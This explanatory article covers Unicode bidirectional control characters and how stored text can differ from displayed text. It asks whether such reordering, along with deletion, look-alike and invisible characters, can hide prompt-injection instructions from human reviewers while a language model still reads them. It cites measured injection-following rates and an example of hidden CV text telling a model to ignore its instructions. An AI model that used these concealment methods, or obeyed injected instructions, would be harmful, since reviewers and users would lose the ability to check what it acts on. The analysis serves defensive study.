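# Bidirectional control characters and hidden instructions in text read by language models

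## Stored text, displayed text and what a language model reads

Bidirectional control characters are invisible characters that influence the order in which text appears on a screen. They are part of Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses to represent writing as numbers. Some scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew, run from right to left, while others, such as the Latin alphabet, run from left to right. Software follows rules to order text that mixes the two, but the rules are sometimes not enough, so Unicode has twelve control characters that writers can add to guide the ordering. These characters can change what a reader sees without changing the order of the letters in the file.

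Most of the time this helps the reader. It is also an old concern in computer security, because a person checks the text on the screen while a program works from the file. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, broaden the concern because they can act on ordinary sentences.

### Characters, bytes and shapes

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point. A code point is usually written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal, so the small Latin letter a is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that explains its design. Most of those in use stand for letters, digits, punctuation and symbols. A few stand for format characters, including the direction controls, which are invisible but affect the characters around them.

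Files and networks carry bytes, so code points must be encoded as bytes. The usual encoding on the web is UTF-8. It uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters (including unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) and two bytes for each code point from U+0080 to U+07FF, a range that includes the basic Hebrew and Arabic letters. Code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF take three bytes, and higher ones take four.

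| Character | Code point | UTF-8 bytes (hexadecimal) | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin small letter a | U+0061 | 61 | a |
| Hebrew letter alef | U+05D0 | D7 90 | א |
| Right-to-left override | U+202E | E2 80 AE | nothing |
| Gothic letter ahsa | U+10330 | F0 90 8C B0 | 𐌰, or an empty box if the font lacks it |

The right-to-left override, a direction control character, takes up as much space in a file as a common Chinese character but has no visible symbol on screen.

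The screen shows glyphs, the shapes that a font supplies for characters. Unicode leaves glyphs to the makers of fonts, and characters and glyphs do not correspond one to one. An Arabic letter has one code point but takes different shapes at the start, in the middle and at the end of a word, while the Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron are three characters that look the same in most fonts. So even when text direction is not an issue, a reader cannot always tell from the screen which characters a file contains. The Unicode Consortium does not expect two programs to draw the same plain text alike. It asks only that each make the text legible according to its intended reading, which is sensible if the writer wants people to read the text.

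### Why there are two orders

Software stores Unicode text in logical order, which is roughly the order in which people type and pronounce it, with the most significant digit of a number first. Thai and Lao are partial exceptions, because some vowels are typed and stored before the consonants they follow in speech. Display order is the order in which the characters appear along the line. The two orders match in purely English text, while in purely Hebrew text the first stored letter appears furthest right and the rest follow leftwards.

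The order in which characters are stored (logical order) differs from the order in which they are displayed when text mixes directions. Hebrew and Arabic text often does, because both languages write numbers from left to right. Someone reading a Hebrew sentence that contains a number reads leftwards to the number, jumps to its left end, reads it rightwards, and then continues to the left of it. An English product name in an Arabic sentence has the same effect. The Unicode Consortium (2026), in its specification of the bidirectional algorithm (the rules that compute display order from logical order), therefore counts Hebrew or Arabic text with numbers as bidirectional even when it contains only one script. By contrast, the West African script N'Ko writes both its letters and its digits from right to left.

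If text is stored in logical order, the order in which it is read, a program has to work out the display order when it draws the text. Storing the display order would avoid this step, but programs would then have to undo the arrangement to search, sort or read the text aloud, and the stored order would change whenever a line broke at a different word.

The Consortium's specification has an example for people who read no right-to-left script. Capitals stand for Arabic or Hebrew letters, small letters for Latin ones:

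```
Stored:     car is THE CAR in arabic
Displayed:  car is RAC EHT in arabic
```

The displayed line looks scrambled to anyone who reads it all from left to right. A reader of Arabic reads the capitals from right to left and gets THE CAR, as stored in the file. Ordinary bidirectional text therefore hides nothing. The stored and displayed orders differ, but a competent reader recovers the stored order without noticing, and in the Unicode Consortium's words "only the display is affected".

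A security problem arises when readers cannot work out the stored order of a text from its display. Direction controls can cause this even in text with no Arabic or Hebrew. They can display English letters in reverse or swap parts of a line, with no change of script to alert the reader. Overrides are the controls that force a direction on letters of any script, and the Unicode Consortium advises writers to avoid them wherever possible for security reasons.

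### What the model receives

Before a language model reads text, a program called the tokeniser goes through the stored sequence from beginning to end, cuts it into pieces (whole words, parts of words, single characters or bytes) and replaces each piece with a number. The model receives only the sequence of these numbered pieces, called tokens, which follows the stored order and has no left or right. Fonts, colours and positions are lost unless an earlier program wrote them into the text as markup. Direction controls are characters, so they also become tokens unless software has already removed them. The Unicode Consortium wants programs to ignore direction controls for every purpose except display, but nobody has built that rule into a language model, so the effect of these characters on a model has to be measured. A model that works from a screenshot instead starts from the display order,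 as a person does.

### Prompt injection and the human check

Differences between stored and displayed text matter mainly because language models can follow instructions in what they read. A model receives documents and instructions in the same stream of tokens. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a model has to process, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A language model only predicts the next token and lacks the strict separation that a database can keep between commands and data. David C therefore thinks developers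 may never fully eliminate the vulnerability.

NIST (2025), the standards institute of the US government, distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who carries out the attack. In direct prompt injection, the model's own user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Hiding the text makes sense mainly in the indirect case, where there is someone to hide it from. The indirect case also includes a user who copies a passage from a website into a chatbot without knowing that it contains hidden instructions, since someone else wrote them.

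It is hard to measure how much harm prompt injection does in practice. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because companies fight prompt injection hard, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks seldom worked, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from a ranking based on practitioners' opinions.

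Since no filter reliably distinguishes instructions from data, organisations rely on human review. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Rewording does little to fool a person, who reads for meaning. The case for human review is probably strongest for configuration files. Many coding agents read a file in each software project that tells them how to build the program and which conventions to follow. A filter that rejected instructions would reject the whole file. Spotting a new line that does not belong takes someone who knows the project, and the natural time to check is when a colleague reviews the proposed change. For documents, the check may be no more than a recruiter opening the CV. Nobody reads the whole web in advance, but moderators look at job advertisements and marketplace listings, and a user who doubts a summary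 can open the page it came from.

All these checks assume that the reviewer and the model have the same text. On the web, that assumption fails even without direction controls. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, along with records from two services that scan internet-connected machines, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors. Most of the hidden instructions were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata or the headers that a server sends before a page. Others were in tiny type or in the same colour as the background.

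Those totals are a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses other wordings and other languages. Khodayari and colleagues do not list direction controls among the hiding methods, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because the visibility tests covered size, contrast, position and overlap, and did not compare the order of the letters on the screen with their order in the file. A reordered instruction could have passed as visible text.

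### The question and its parts

Can someone store a text so that a model reads an instruction that a careful person looking at the screen does not? A careful person here is one who knows the language, reads every line, and uses the usual program for that kind of text, but does not inspect the bytes or run a scanner. Such a person might miss the instruction because they see a different, harmless sentence in its place, or because they see a jumble. A jumble hides the instruction much less well, since it gives a careful reader reason to look again.

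What the screen shows depends on both the text and the program that displays it. One editor may apply a direction control invisibly, while another shows a mark in its place, so a disguise that works in a mail program can be obvious in a code editor. To find out whether a disguise works in a particular program, someone has to display the text in that program and, ideally, show it to readers.

The text that reaches the model can differ from the stored text, because other software often processes the file before the tokeniser does. Of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 7,887 were in server headers, which visitors do not see and which do not reach a model if its software passes on only the plain text of the page. Instructions hidden by reordering, however, remain when the software strips out the direction controls. The letters stay in their stored order, and the model receives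 the instruction without the control characters. Stripping the controls protects a reviewer only if it happens before the reviewer reads the text.

Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models follow injected instructions that reach them. They took 100 instructions from their collection, presented the pages containing them in four forms to 13 models, and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and small models did so in 8.0%. With the HTML markup left in, the rate fell to 1.1%. Some of that fall may be spurious, because pages with markup are long and 20.3% of those runs ended in an error. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The task was a single summary, so the rates may not hold for agents that use tools and work through many steps.

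These rates were for instructions with their letters in ordinary order. They suggest that any experiment with direction controls also needs to test the same instruction without them for comparison. If a model ignores a reordered instruction, the controls may have confused it, or it might have ignored the instruction in any form.

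## How the Unicode bidirectional algorithm sets display order

The Unicode bidirectional algorithm is a set of exact rules, so a person can work out by hand what a direction control will do to a line of text. The Unicode Consortium publishes the rules as Annex #9 of the Unicode Standard, currently revision 52, dated 1 September 2026, for Unicode 18.0. To conform to the standard, a program that displays right-to-left characters has to put them in the order these rules give, apart from a short list of permitted exceptions.

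The algorithm gives every character a whole number called its level. Characters at even levels run from left to right and characters at odd levels from right to left, and a higher number means deeper nesting. In an English paragraph the English is at level 0, a quotation in Arabic is at level 1, and an English brand name inside the Arabic quotation is at level 2. A program finds the levels and then the order in five steps:

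1. It splits the text into paragraphs.
2. It looks up the directional type of each character and chooses a base direction for the paragraph.
3. It reads through the paragraph and changes the level wherever a direction control opens or closes a stretch of text.
4. It settles the direction of numbers, spaces and punctuation from the characters around them, and adjusts the levels to match.
5. It breaks the paragraph into lines and reverses parts of each line according to the levels.

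### Paragraphs and character types

The algorithm ends a paragraph at a newline or a paragraph separator character. Programs may also set paragraph boundaries themselves, for instance around each table cell. Characters in one paragraph do not affect the order of characters in another.

Unicode assigns each character a directional type. Letters have strong types. Latin and Cyrillic letters and Chinese characters are left-to-right, while Hebrew and Arabic letters are right-to-left. Arabic letters have a separate type from Hebrew letters, but the two differ only in their effect on numbers. The digits 0 to 9 have a weak type, as do characters that often form part of a number, such as plus and minus signs, currency signs, commas and full stops. Spaces, quotation marks, brackets and most other punctuation are neutral and take their direction from the surrounding text.

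The first strong character in the paragraph normally decides the base direction. If that character is right-to-left, the paragraph starts at level 1, and otherwise it starts at level 0. A program may also set the base direction itself, for example when the whole page is in Hebrew.

### A line without direction controls

The line about the car, in which capitals stand for Arabic or Hebrew letters, contains no controls at all. The Unicode Consortium gives its types and levels as follows, with hyphens for the neutral spaces:

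```
Stored:     car is THE CAR in arabic
Types:      LLL-LL-RRR-RRR-LL-LLLLLL
Levels:     000000011111110000000000
Displayed:  car is RAC EHT in arabic
```

The first strong character is the c of "car", so the base level is 0, and without controls every character begins at that level. A neutral character, such as a space, takes the direction of the strong characters on either side of it if they have the same direction, so the space between THE and CAR becomes right-to-left. If they differ, the neutral takes the direction of its current level, so the spaces before and after THE CAR become left-to-right.

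The program then adjusts the level of each character according to its direction:

| Direction of the character | At an even level | At an odd level |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | stays | rises by 1 |
| Right-to-left | rises by 1 | stays |
| Number | rises by 2 | rises by 1 |

THE CAR, including the space, rises to level 1, and the rest of the line stays at 0. The program then applies the standard's reversal rule, L2. It starts with the highest level on the line and reverses every unbroken run of characters at that level or above. It repeats this one level at a time, down through the lowest odd level. The only odd level in this line is 1, so a single reversal turns THE CAR into RAC EHT.

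The algorithm reverses a level 2 run twice. The second reversal restores the order of its letters, but it also includes neighbouring characters at level 1, so the run may move to a different place on the line. Because the letters return to their original order, text at any even level reads from left to right, however deeply it is nested.

The base direction can matter as much as any control. Suppose a program displays the same line on a Hebrew page and sets the base direction to right-to-left. The paragraph now starts at level 1, the English words rise to level 2, and the line comes out as:

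```
in arabic RAC EHT car is
```

A reader who knows that the paragraph runs from right to left starts at "car is" and reads the sentence as stored, while one who assumes it runs from left to right, like English, starts with the sentence's last phrase.

### Numbers and punctuation

Numbers inside Arabic or Hebrew text follow separate rules. To decide how to treat a number written in the digits 0 to 9, the program searches backwards for the nearest strong character. If that character is left-to-right, the number is treated as left-to-right text. If it is right-to-left, the number keeps its own type and gets a higher level than the letters around it, which keeps its digits in order. A single comma or full stop between two digits becomes part of the number, as does a currency sign beside it, but elsewhere these characters are neutral.

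Two examples from the Unicode Consortium show the difference:

```
Stored:     he said "THE VALUES ARE 123, 456, 789, OK".
Displayed:  he said "KO ,789 ,456 ,123 ERA SEULAV EHT".

Stored:     IT IS A bmw 500, OK.
Displayed:  .KO ,bmw 500 A SI TI
```

In the first line, each number reads from left to right, but the list runs from right to left because the commas and spaces between the numbers take the direction of the Arabic. In the second, 500 follows a Latin word and takes its direction, so "bmw 500" stays together as a reader would want.

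These rules amount to guesses about what the writer meant, and they can go wrong. The Unicode Consortium gives the case of a web page whose footer lists several links with hyphens between them. The page is in Arabic, but the translator has left two words in English:

```
Stored:     ADVERTISING programs - business SOLUTIONS
Displayed:  SNOITULOS programs - business GNISITREVDA
```

The hyphen has an English word on each side, so it becomes left-to-right, and "programs - business" displays as a single left-to-right unit. A reader of Arabic starts from the right and sees links to "advertising business" and "programs solutions". A competent reader can usually recover the stored order of ordinary mixed text, but this case is an exception, even though the text has no direction controls and nobody intended to mislead. Adding an invisible right-to-left mark, which is itself a direction control,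 next to the hyphen fixes the problem.

### The twelve direction controls

W3C's *How to use Unicode controls for bidi text*, a guide from the web's standards body, recommends the controls to people writing plain text, which has no markup for setting direction. The full set follows.

| Code point | Name and abbreviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| U+200E | Left-to-right mark (LRM) | Acts as an invisible left-to-right letter |
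| U+200F | Right-to-left mark (RLM) | Acts as an invisible Hebrew letter |
| U+061C | Arabic letter mark (ALM) | Acts as an invisible Arabic letter |
| U+202A | Left-to-right embedding (LRE) | Opens a left-to-right directional embedding |
| U+202B | Right-to-left embedding (RLE) | Opens a right-to-left directional embedding |
| U+202D | Left-to-right override (LRO) | Forces the characters after it to be left-to-right |
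| U+202E | Right-to-left override (RLO) | Forces the characters after it to be right-to-left |
| U+202C | Pop directional formatting (PDF) | Closes the latest directional embedding or override still open |
| U+2066 | Left-to-right isolate (LRI) | Opens a left-to-right isolate |
| U+2067 | Right-to-left isolate (RLI) | Opens a right-to-left isolate |
| U+2068 | First strong isolate (FSI) | Opens an isolate that takes its direction from its first strong character |
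| U+2069 | Pop directional isolate (PDI) | Closes the latest isolate still open, with any directional embedding or override left open inside it |

The three marks are the mildest. In another of the Unicode Consortium's examples, an Arabic quotation ends in an exclamation mark, which stands between an Arabic letter and the closing quotation mark. The program takes it for part of the English sentence and puts it at the wrong end of the quotation. If the writer adds a right-to-left mark after it, the exclamation mark has right-to-left characters on both sides and moves to where it belongs:

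```
Stored:          he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.
Displayed:       he said "RETAW DEEN I!", and expired.
With the mark:   he said "!RETAW DEEN I", and expired.
```

Directional embeddings, overrides and isolates apply to a stretch of text, from an opening control to a closing one. For all three, a right-to-left control raises the level to the next odd number, and a left-to-right control raises it to the next even number. In an ordinary English paragraph, a right-to-left stretch therefore begins at level 1 and a left-to-right stretch at level 2. The three differ in how they affect the characters inside the stretch and the text around it.

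Only an override changes the types of the characters inside it. After a right-to-left override, a Latin letter, a digit and a comma all count as right-to-left letters. In a directional embedding or an isolate, every character keeps its own type, and the control sets only the fallback direction for neutral characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm* (2018), a draft of an earlier revision of the annex, specifies that each opening control adds an entry to a stack, recording the new level and whether an override is in force. Directional embeddings and isolates always add an entry without an override, so an outer override does not affect the letters of an isolate nested inside it.

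Outside the stretch, isolates are the gentler kind. The text before and after an isolate behaves as if a single neutral character stood in the isolate's place. A directional embedding acts on its neighbours more like a strong letter, which has odd results when a number comes next. The Unicode Consortium shows this with a book title in Arabic that ends in the word "java". The square brackets mark where the controls open and close the stretch:

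```
Stored:                     it is called "[AN INTRODUCTION TO java]" - $19.95 in hardcover.
With an isolate:            it is called "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA" - $19.95 in hardcover.
With directional embedding: it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.
```

When the Arabic title is an isolate, the backwards search from the price skips it and reaches the English word "called", so the price is treated as ordinary left-to-right text. When the title is a directional embedding, the search stops at the end of the title, and that boundary counts as right-to-left. The price, along with the quotation mark and dash before it, is then ordered with the Arabic and appears on the far side of the title. Unicode added isolates in version 6.3 because directional embeddings had turned out to disturb the surrounding text too much. The Consortium left the older controls unchanged for documents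 that rely on them, and encourages writers of new documents to use isolates.

### An account number that displays backwards

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), a study of invisible text changes that disrupt language software, gives a clear example of an override. One sentence contains an account number stored as 4321 with a right-to-left override in front of it. The screen shows 1234, but the translation system tested in the study gave 4321.

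```
Stored:     Send money to account [RLO]4321
Levels:     0000000000000000000000     1111
Displayed:  Send money to account 1234
```

The first strong character is the S of "Send", so the base level is 0 and the words stay at that level. At the override, the program raises the level to the next odd number, 1, and treats every character that follows as a right-to-left letter. The rules that keep digits in left-to-right order therefore don't apply to the number. The space before the number lies between a left-to-right letter and a right-to-left stretch, so it takes the direction of its own level and stays at 0. Right-to-left characters at an odd level keep their level, so the four digits stay at level 1 and are reversed once, which turns 4321 into 1234.

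A right-to-left isolate or a right-to-left directional embedding would not have reversed the digits. Either would also have put them at level 1, but they would still have been treated as digits, and the algorithm raises digits at an odd level by one. At level 2, they would have been reversed twice and displayed as 4321.

The stored sentence has no closing control, so the override lasts until the end of the paragraph. Nothing follows the number in this example, but a full stop after it would also have become right-to-left and appeared in front of the number, as ".1234".

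A reader has no reason to doubt the displayed line, because 1234 and 4321 are equally plausible account numbers. Reordering is harder to hide in English words, which usually look like nonsense when reversed, as RAC and EHT do. The example may therefore make whole sentences seem easier to disguise than they are.

### The letters abc in an isolate and in an override

The same reasoning settles a point on which the published literature contains a mistake. Take the Latin letters abc, alone in a paragraph, and put them first in a right-to-left isolate and then in a right-to-left override:

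| Step | Right-to-left isolate | Right-to-left override |
|---|---|---|
| Base level of the paragraph | 0 | 0 |
| Level inside the stretch | 1 | 1 |
| Direction of the letters | left-to-right, as usual | right-to-left, forced |
| Level after adjustment | 2 | 1 |
| Number of reversals | two | one |
| Displayed | abc | cba |

The algorithm raises left-to-right letters at an odd level by one, so the letters abc in the isolate move from level 1 to level 2. It then reverses them twice, which leaves them reading abc. If the base direction is right-to-left, the isolate starts at level 3 and the letters rise to level 4, so the algorithm reverses them four times and they still read abc.

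*Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson's paper on program code that displays in a misleading order, gives a different result. Its first toy example puts a, b and c inside a right-to-left isolate and shows the display order as c b a. That is wrong under the annex's rules, whether or not the spaces between the letters are part of the text, because a space between two left-to-right letters is treated as left-to-right.

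One of the Unicode Consortium's own examples confirms this. It is a right-to-left isolate that contains a Latin word followed by right-to-left text:

```
Stored:                     [RLI]car MEANS CAR.[PDI]
Levels inside the isolate:       22211111111111
After reversing level 2:         rac MEANS CAR.
After reversing levels 1-2:      .RAC SNAEM car
```

The word "car" moves from the left end of the line to the right end, but its letters stay in order.

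Boucher and Anderson's table of controls suggests how the slip arose. It describes the right-to-left isolate as a control that will "force" the following text to run from right to left, whereas the Consortium uses that word only for overrides. The slides for their conference talk repeat the example with the control labelled only "RTL". The slide would be correct if the label stood for a right-to-left override.

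The error does little damage to the paper's argument. Boucher and Anderson's next example uses nested isolates to swap the groups abc and def, and the Unicode rules do produce that result. Each group is at level 2 inside a stretch at level 1. The algorithm first reverses each group, then reverses the whole stretch, which restores the letter order within each group and leaves the groups as def abc. Isolates can therefore reorder whole words or phrases in an English line while keeping every word legible. This may be a more serious means of concealment than reversing letters, because a reader is much more likely to accept normal words in an unexpected order than words spelt backwards.

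### Brackets

In Unicode, characters such as brackets appear as their mirror images when their direction is right-to-left, because an opening bracket would otherwise look like a closing one when the text is reversed. For example, U+0028 is officially named "left parenthesis" but means "opening parenthesis". It appears as "(" in left-to-right text and as ")" in right-to-left text, and the stored code point is the same in both.

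Mirroring makes reordered text harder to notice. Under a right-to-left override, the stored text (abc) displays as (cba), with its brackets facing the usual way. Without mirroring, it would display as )cba(, and the backward brackets might alert a reader. The less-than and greater-than signs are also mirrored, and Boucher and Anderson single them out as a danger in program code.

Since version 6.3, the algorithm also matches each opening bracket with its closing partner and gives both the same direction. Before that, the two could face inconsistent ways, and some writers had no easy way to add a control character. According to the Unicode Consortium, people typed whatever looked right on the screen, such as two opening brackets that displayed as a proper pair. The stored text in such files differs from its appearance because honest writers were trying to make it legible.

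### Limits on what a control can do

The effect of every control stops at the end of its paragraph, even if the writer never closed it. Automatic line breaks do not end a paragraph, so the effect can cover many lines in a long one.

Nesting stops at level 125, and opening controls that would take the text past that level have no effect. The Unicode Consortium set the limit so that all programs can reserve the same amount of memory and produce the same result, and has promised never to change it. The limit hardly restricts people who arrange text by hand, since the display becomes muddled after only a few layers. It matters more for software that wraps every piece of text it inserts in another isolate. Past level 125, the innermost isolates stop working and the text may display in the wrong order.

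Line wrapping is a more practical restriction. The program computes levels for the whole paragraph but reverses the text one line at a time, after it has decided where the lines break. If a narrow window breaks the example about the car after THE, the reader sees:

```
car is EHT
RAC in arabic
```

Line breaks also affect display order under a right-to-left override. The stored text "abc def" displays as "fed cba" on one line. If the line breaks between the two groups, "cba" appears on the first line and "fed" on the second, so the groups are in their stored order but their letters are still reversed. The display order of a long rearranged passage therefore depends on the window width and type size, which the writer seldom controls. This doesn't protect readers from a rearranged string as short as an account number, because it normally fits on one line.

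Programs also differ in how much of the algorithm they support. The Unicode Consortium's 2018 draft describes four classes. The first does not arrange right-to-left text, the second does but responds only to the three marks, the third also supports directional embeddings and overrides, and the fourth supports everything, including isolates. A line that uses isolates can therefore look different in two programs that both follow the standard.

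### The Consortium's own warnings

The Unicode Consortium says programs should ignore direction controls for everything except display, including when they compare two texts, divide a text into words, parse it or work out the value of a number. This makes sense for searching, since a user who looks for a word should find it even if it contains an invisible mark. Under the same rule, a payment program should discard the override in the account number and use account 4321, but this doesn't help the reader, who saw a different number on the screen.

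The Consortium advises against overrides but accepts a narrow use for them in part numbers that mix English letters, Hebrew letters and digits and must run from right to left. It recommends isolates. Banning overrides would prevent the backwards account number and inconvenience few people, but isolates could still change the order of words.

A program may make exceptions to the display rules. For example, it may split a line into segments, apply the algorithm to each one separately, and display the segments in a fixed order. The Unicode Consortium discouraged such exceptions in the 2018 draft, saying they make it harder to exchange text and can lead to security problems. The current revision still warns about security but recommends the exceptions wherever the order of the segments matters more than the order on the screen, as it does in program code.

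The Unicode Consortium warns that a program that edits text without tracking where each control character's effect begins and ends can change the appearance of large parts of the text. For example, if a program deletes the character that closes an override but leaves the one that opens it, the override continues to the end of the paragraph.

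## Rearranged text and invisible text conceal different things

A bidirectional override can make the account number 4321 display as 1234, but it cannot hide any of the digits. Other Unicode characters can encode a whole sentence without displaying anything. Researchers often study the two together under a name such as "imperceptible" text. They are different problems for someone who checks a document before a model reads it, because only rearranged text leaves anything visible to notice.

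### What counts as hidden

Boucher and colleagues call a change to a text imperceptible if a standards-compliant program displays the changed text exactly like the original, or if the average reader would miss the difference in a common font. This definition suits their experiments, which alter the characters in an ordinary sentence and compare the results. A recruiter who opens a CV has no original to compare it with. For the recruiter, it matters whether the screen reveals any instructions to a model that the file contains.

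For prompt injection, a text hides an instruction if a model can read the instruction in the stored characters but a careful person who reads the display does not learn its content. In principle, this is easy to test. One group of people lists every instruction they find in the text on the screen, and another group does the same from the stored characters. The text hides any instruction that appears only on the second list, or that differs there in a detail such as an account number.

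Someone in the screen group might also write that one line makes no sense, so it helps to distinguish two degrees of hiding. An instruction is out of view if the screen shows none of its characters, and disguised if the screen shows them all in a form the reader does not recognise as that instruction.

### Why reordering cannot take text off the screen

Direction controls can disguise an instruction, but they cannot put it out of view. The argument has three premises:

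1. A program that follows the standard displays every visible character. The Unicode Consortium requires programs to show "all visible representations of characters", leaving out only formatting characters.
2. No step of the bidirectional algorithm deletes a visible character. The algorithm assigns levels, reverses runs, mirrors brackets and keeps accents with their letters. One rule, X9, does remove characters, but it covers only some of the direction controls and the "boundary neutrals", a class of control characters and others that normally draw nothing.
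3. A model that works from text receives the stored characters.

If all three hold, every letter of an instruction that the model reads is also on the screen, in some order.

The displayed line is therefore an anagram of the stored one, which is also how Boucher and Anderson describe their attack on program code. A sixty-letter instruction still appears as sixty letters on the screen. To display a harmless sentence instead, an attacker has to build it from exactly the same letters, spaces and punctuation marks, and only brackets and other mirrored characters can change shape. Adding words to improve the disguise doesn't remove this constraint, because the model receives those words too.

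The premises don't always hold. Browsers don't display HTML comments or metadata, so an instruction can be hidden there without a direction control. Software may also add or drop text before the model receives it. The argument doesn't cover an instruction written entirely in invisible characters, because the Consortium's requirement excludes formatting characters.

Even where the premises hold, people do not take in everything on a screen. A reviewer may mistake a row of reversed words for a product code or a damaged file and move on, so the disguise can work even though every letter is visible. Boucher and Anderson think a human reviewer is very likely to notice a random reordering of program code, but they did not test this on reviewers. Code is also a favourable case, because people who review it expect every line to have a purpose, while someone skimming a long web page has less reason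 to stop at strange text.

In October 2024, *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, linked to a file in which two square brackets enclose a dozen characters that browsers should not display. Several readers saw a string of accented letters and symbols there instead, and one correctly explained that the software had guessed the wrong character encoding. These readers knew that the file was odd and were looking for the reason. A reviewer without that warning could easily give the same innocent explanation for text that somebody had scrambled on purpose.

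A reviewer who knows no Arabic will also miss an instruction in plain Arabic, and direction controls add little to that risk. If the reviewer uses machine translation, it may even reveal text that the controls disguise on screen, as it did with the account number, because the translation system works from the stored order.

Numbers are a harder problem, because having to use the same characters in a different order hardly restricts someone who wants to disguise a number. Dates, prices and reference codes share the account number's weakness to varying degrees. The rest of the sentence can be displayed normally, and the reader may well approve it.

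### Three ways the file and the screen can disagree

How well a reordering hides an instruction depends on which version makes sense: the stored text, the displayed text or both.

| Stored text | Displayed text | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Scrambled | "THE CAR" displays as "RAC EHT", if the capitals are English letters under an override |
| Scrambled | Fluent | Letters stored backwards between overrides display as a normal word |
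| Fluent | Fluent, with another meaning | Account 4321 displays as account 1234 |

When the stored text is fluent and the display is scrambled, the model can read the instruction easily because it receives an ordinary sentence with a few control characters around it. The instruction stays hidden only if the person overlooks the jumbled text or can't make sense of it. Most people could work out RAC EHT in a few seconds if they tried, so plain reversal hides an instruction only from readers who don't stop to decode it. A more thorough shuffle would take longer to undo but would look at least as strange.

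When the displayed text is fluent but the stored text is scrambled, a person can read it more easily than a model can. Boucher and colleagues illustrate their reordering attack with a string stored in reverse and surrounded by overrides that make it display normally. The model has to put the letters back in order to read what the person reads, and if it fails, it is left with nonsense. In either case, the text hides no instruction from the person.

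This arrangement can hide text from machines. Boucher and colleagues worry that it would help people get abusive material past content filters, since readers would have no trouble with it. In prompt injection, an automatic filter placed before the model might miss a scrambled instruction that the model then reconstructs, although anyone who looked at the page would see it. Text can also be out of order for innocent reasons. According to W3C's *Visual vs. logical ordering of text*, some mainframes still store old right-to-left data in display order, and software has to convert it for use on the web. A model that received this data unconverted would get words spelt backwards, even though the file contained no direction controls.

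The most troubling texts make sense both ways. The Unicode Consortium has an example from programming that uses no direction controls. A double equals sign compares two values, and the capitals stand for a Hebrew name that a programmer has given to a quantity:

```
Stored:     x + TAV == 1
Displayed:  x + 1 == VAT
```

The computer adds the variable with a Hebrew name to x and compares the total with 1. A person reading the screen will think it adds 1 to x and compares the total with the Hebrew-named variable. Knowing Hebrew doesn't prevent this mistake, because both versions are valid comparisons.

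Whether a line has two readings can also depend on who reads it. In the Consortium's Arabic sentence with the list 123, 456, 789, a reader of Arabic reads the numbers in the order they are stored. An English speaker who reads only the numbers, from left to right, gets 789, 456, 123.

The person reads what the screen shows and the model reads what the file contains, so neither has to do anything unusual with a text of this kind. Such a text is hard to find, however. Isolates make it easier because they can swap whole words without reversing any letters, but the words still have to make sense in both orders. In ordinary prose, that probably limits the method to small changes, such as swapping two names or two figures. The published examples change a number, a comparison or the order of a few items, which is much less than making a whole instruction look like an unrelated sentence.

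### Look-alike letters and deletion characters

Boucher and colleagues sort imperceptible changes into four classes: reordering, look-alike letters, deletion characters and invisible characters. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand program code, uses the same four.

When Boucher and colleagues replaced one Latin a in "paypal" with a look-alike Cyrillic letter, Google Translate's Russian translation was the word for "father". Look-alike letters, like text stored backwards, can make a machine misread text. A person still sees every word in its proper place, so look-alike letters alone cannot hide an instruction from a reader.

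That difficulty may be shrinking. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a search for characters that would make exam questions unreadable for chatbots but not for students. Popular models often recognised a look-alike and restored the original character, but most of them failed on one version of the digit 7 that people could read easily.

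Deletion characters, which include the backspace and the carriage return, remove visible letters from the screen. The carriage return sends the program back to the start of the line, where it writes over the existing text. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the stored text is "Hello", a carriage return and "Goodbye World". The reader sees only "Goodbye World", but a model that receives the stored text also gets "Hello". Deletion characters therefore break the premise that every visible character is displayed, although the bidirectional algorithm itself deletes nothing.

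A detector of abusive language rated the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic. The score fell to 8.2% when extra letters were added, each followed by a backspace to erase it from the display. But text containing these backspaces is hard to deliver. Most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so a victim who copies and pastes the passage leaves the hidden part behind, and the attacker has to get the raw text to the model another way.

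### Characters that draw nothing

Research on tracing training data shows how direction controls differ from truly invisible characters. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) wanted to let authors mark their documents with invisible characters and later find out whether somebody had trained a model on them. The marks had to leave the visible text unchanged.

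Researchers screened all 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters, displaying each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They rejected visible characters, such as the Arabic number sign, and characters that altered the layout, such as the right-to-left override, which left 130. They then dropped another nine bidirectional characters and used the remaining 121 in the main experiments.

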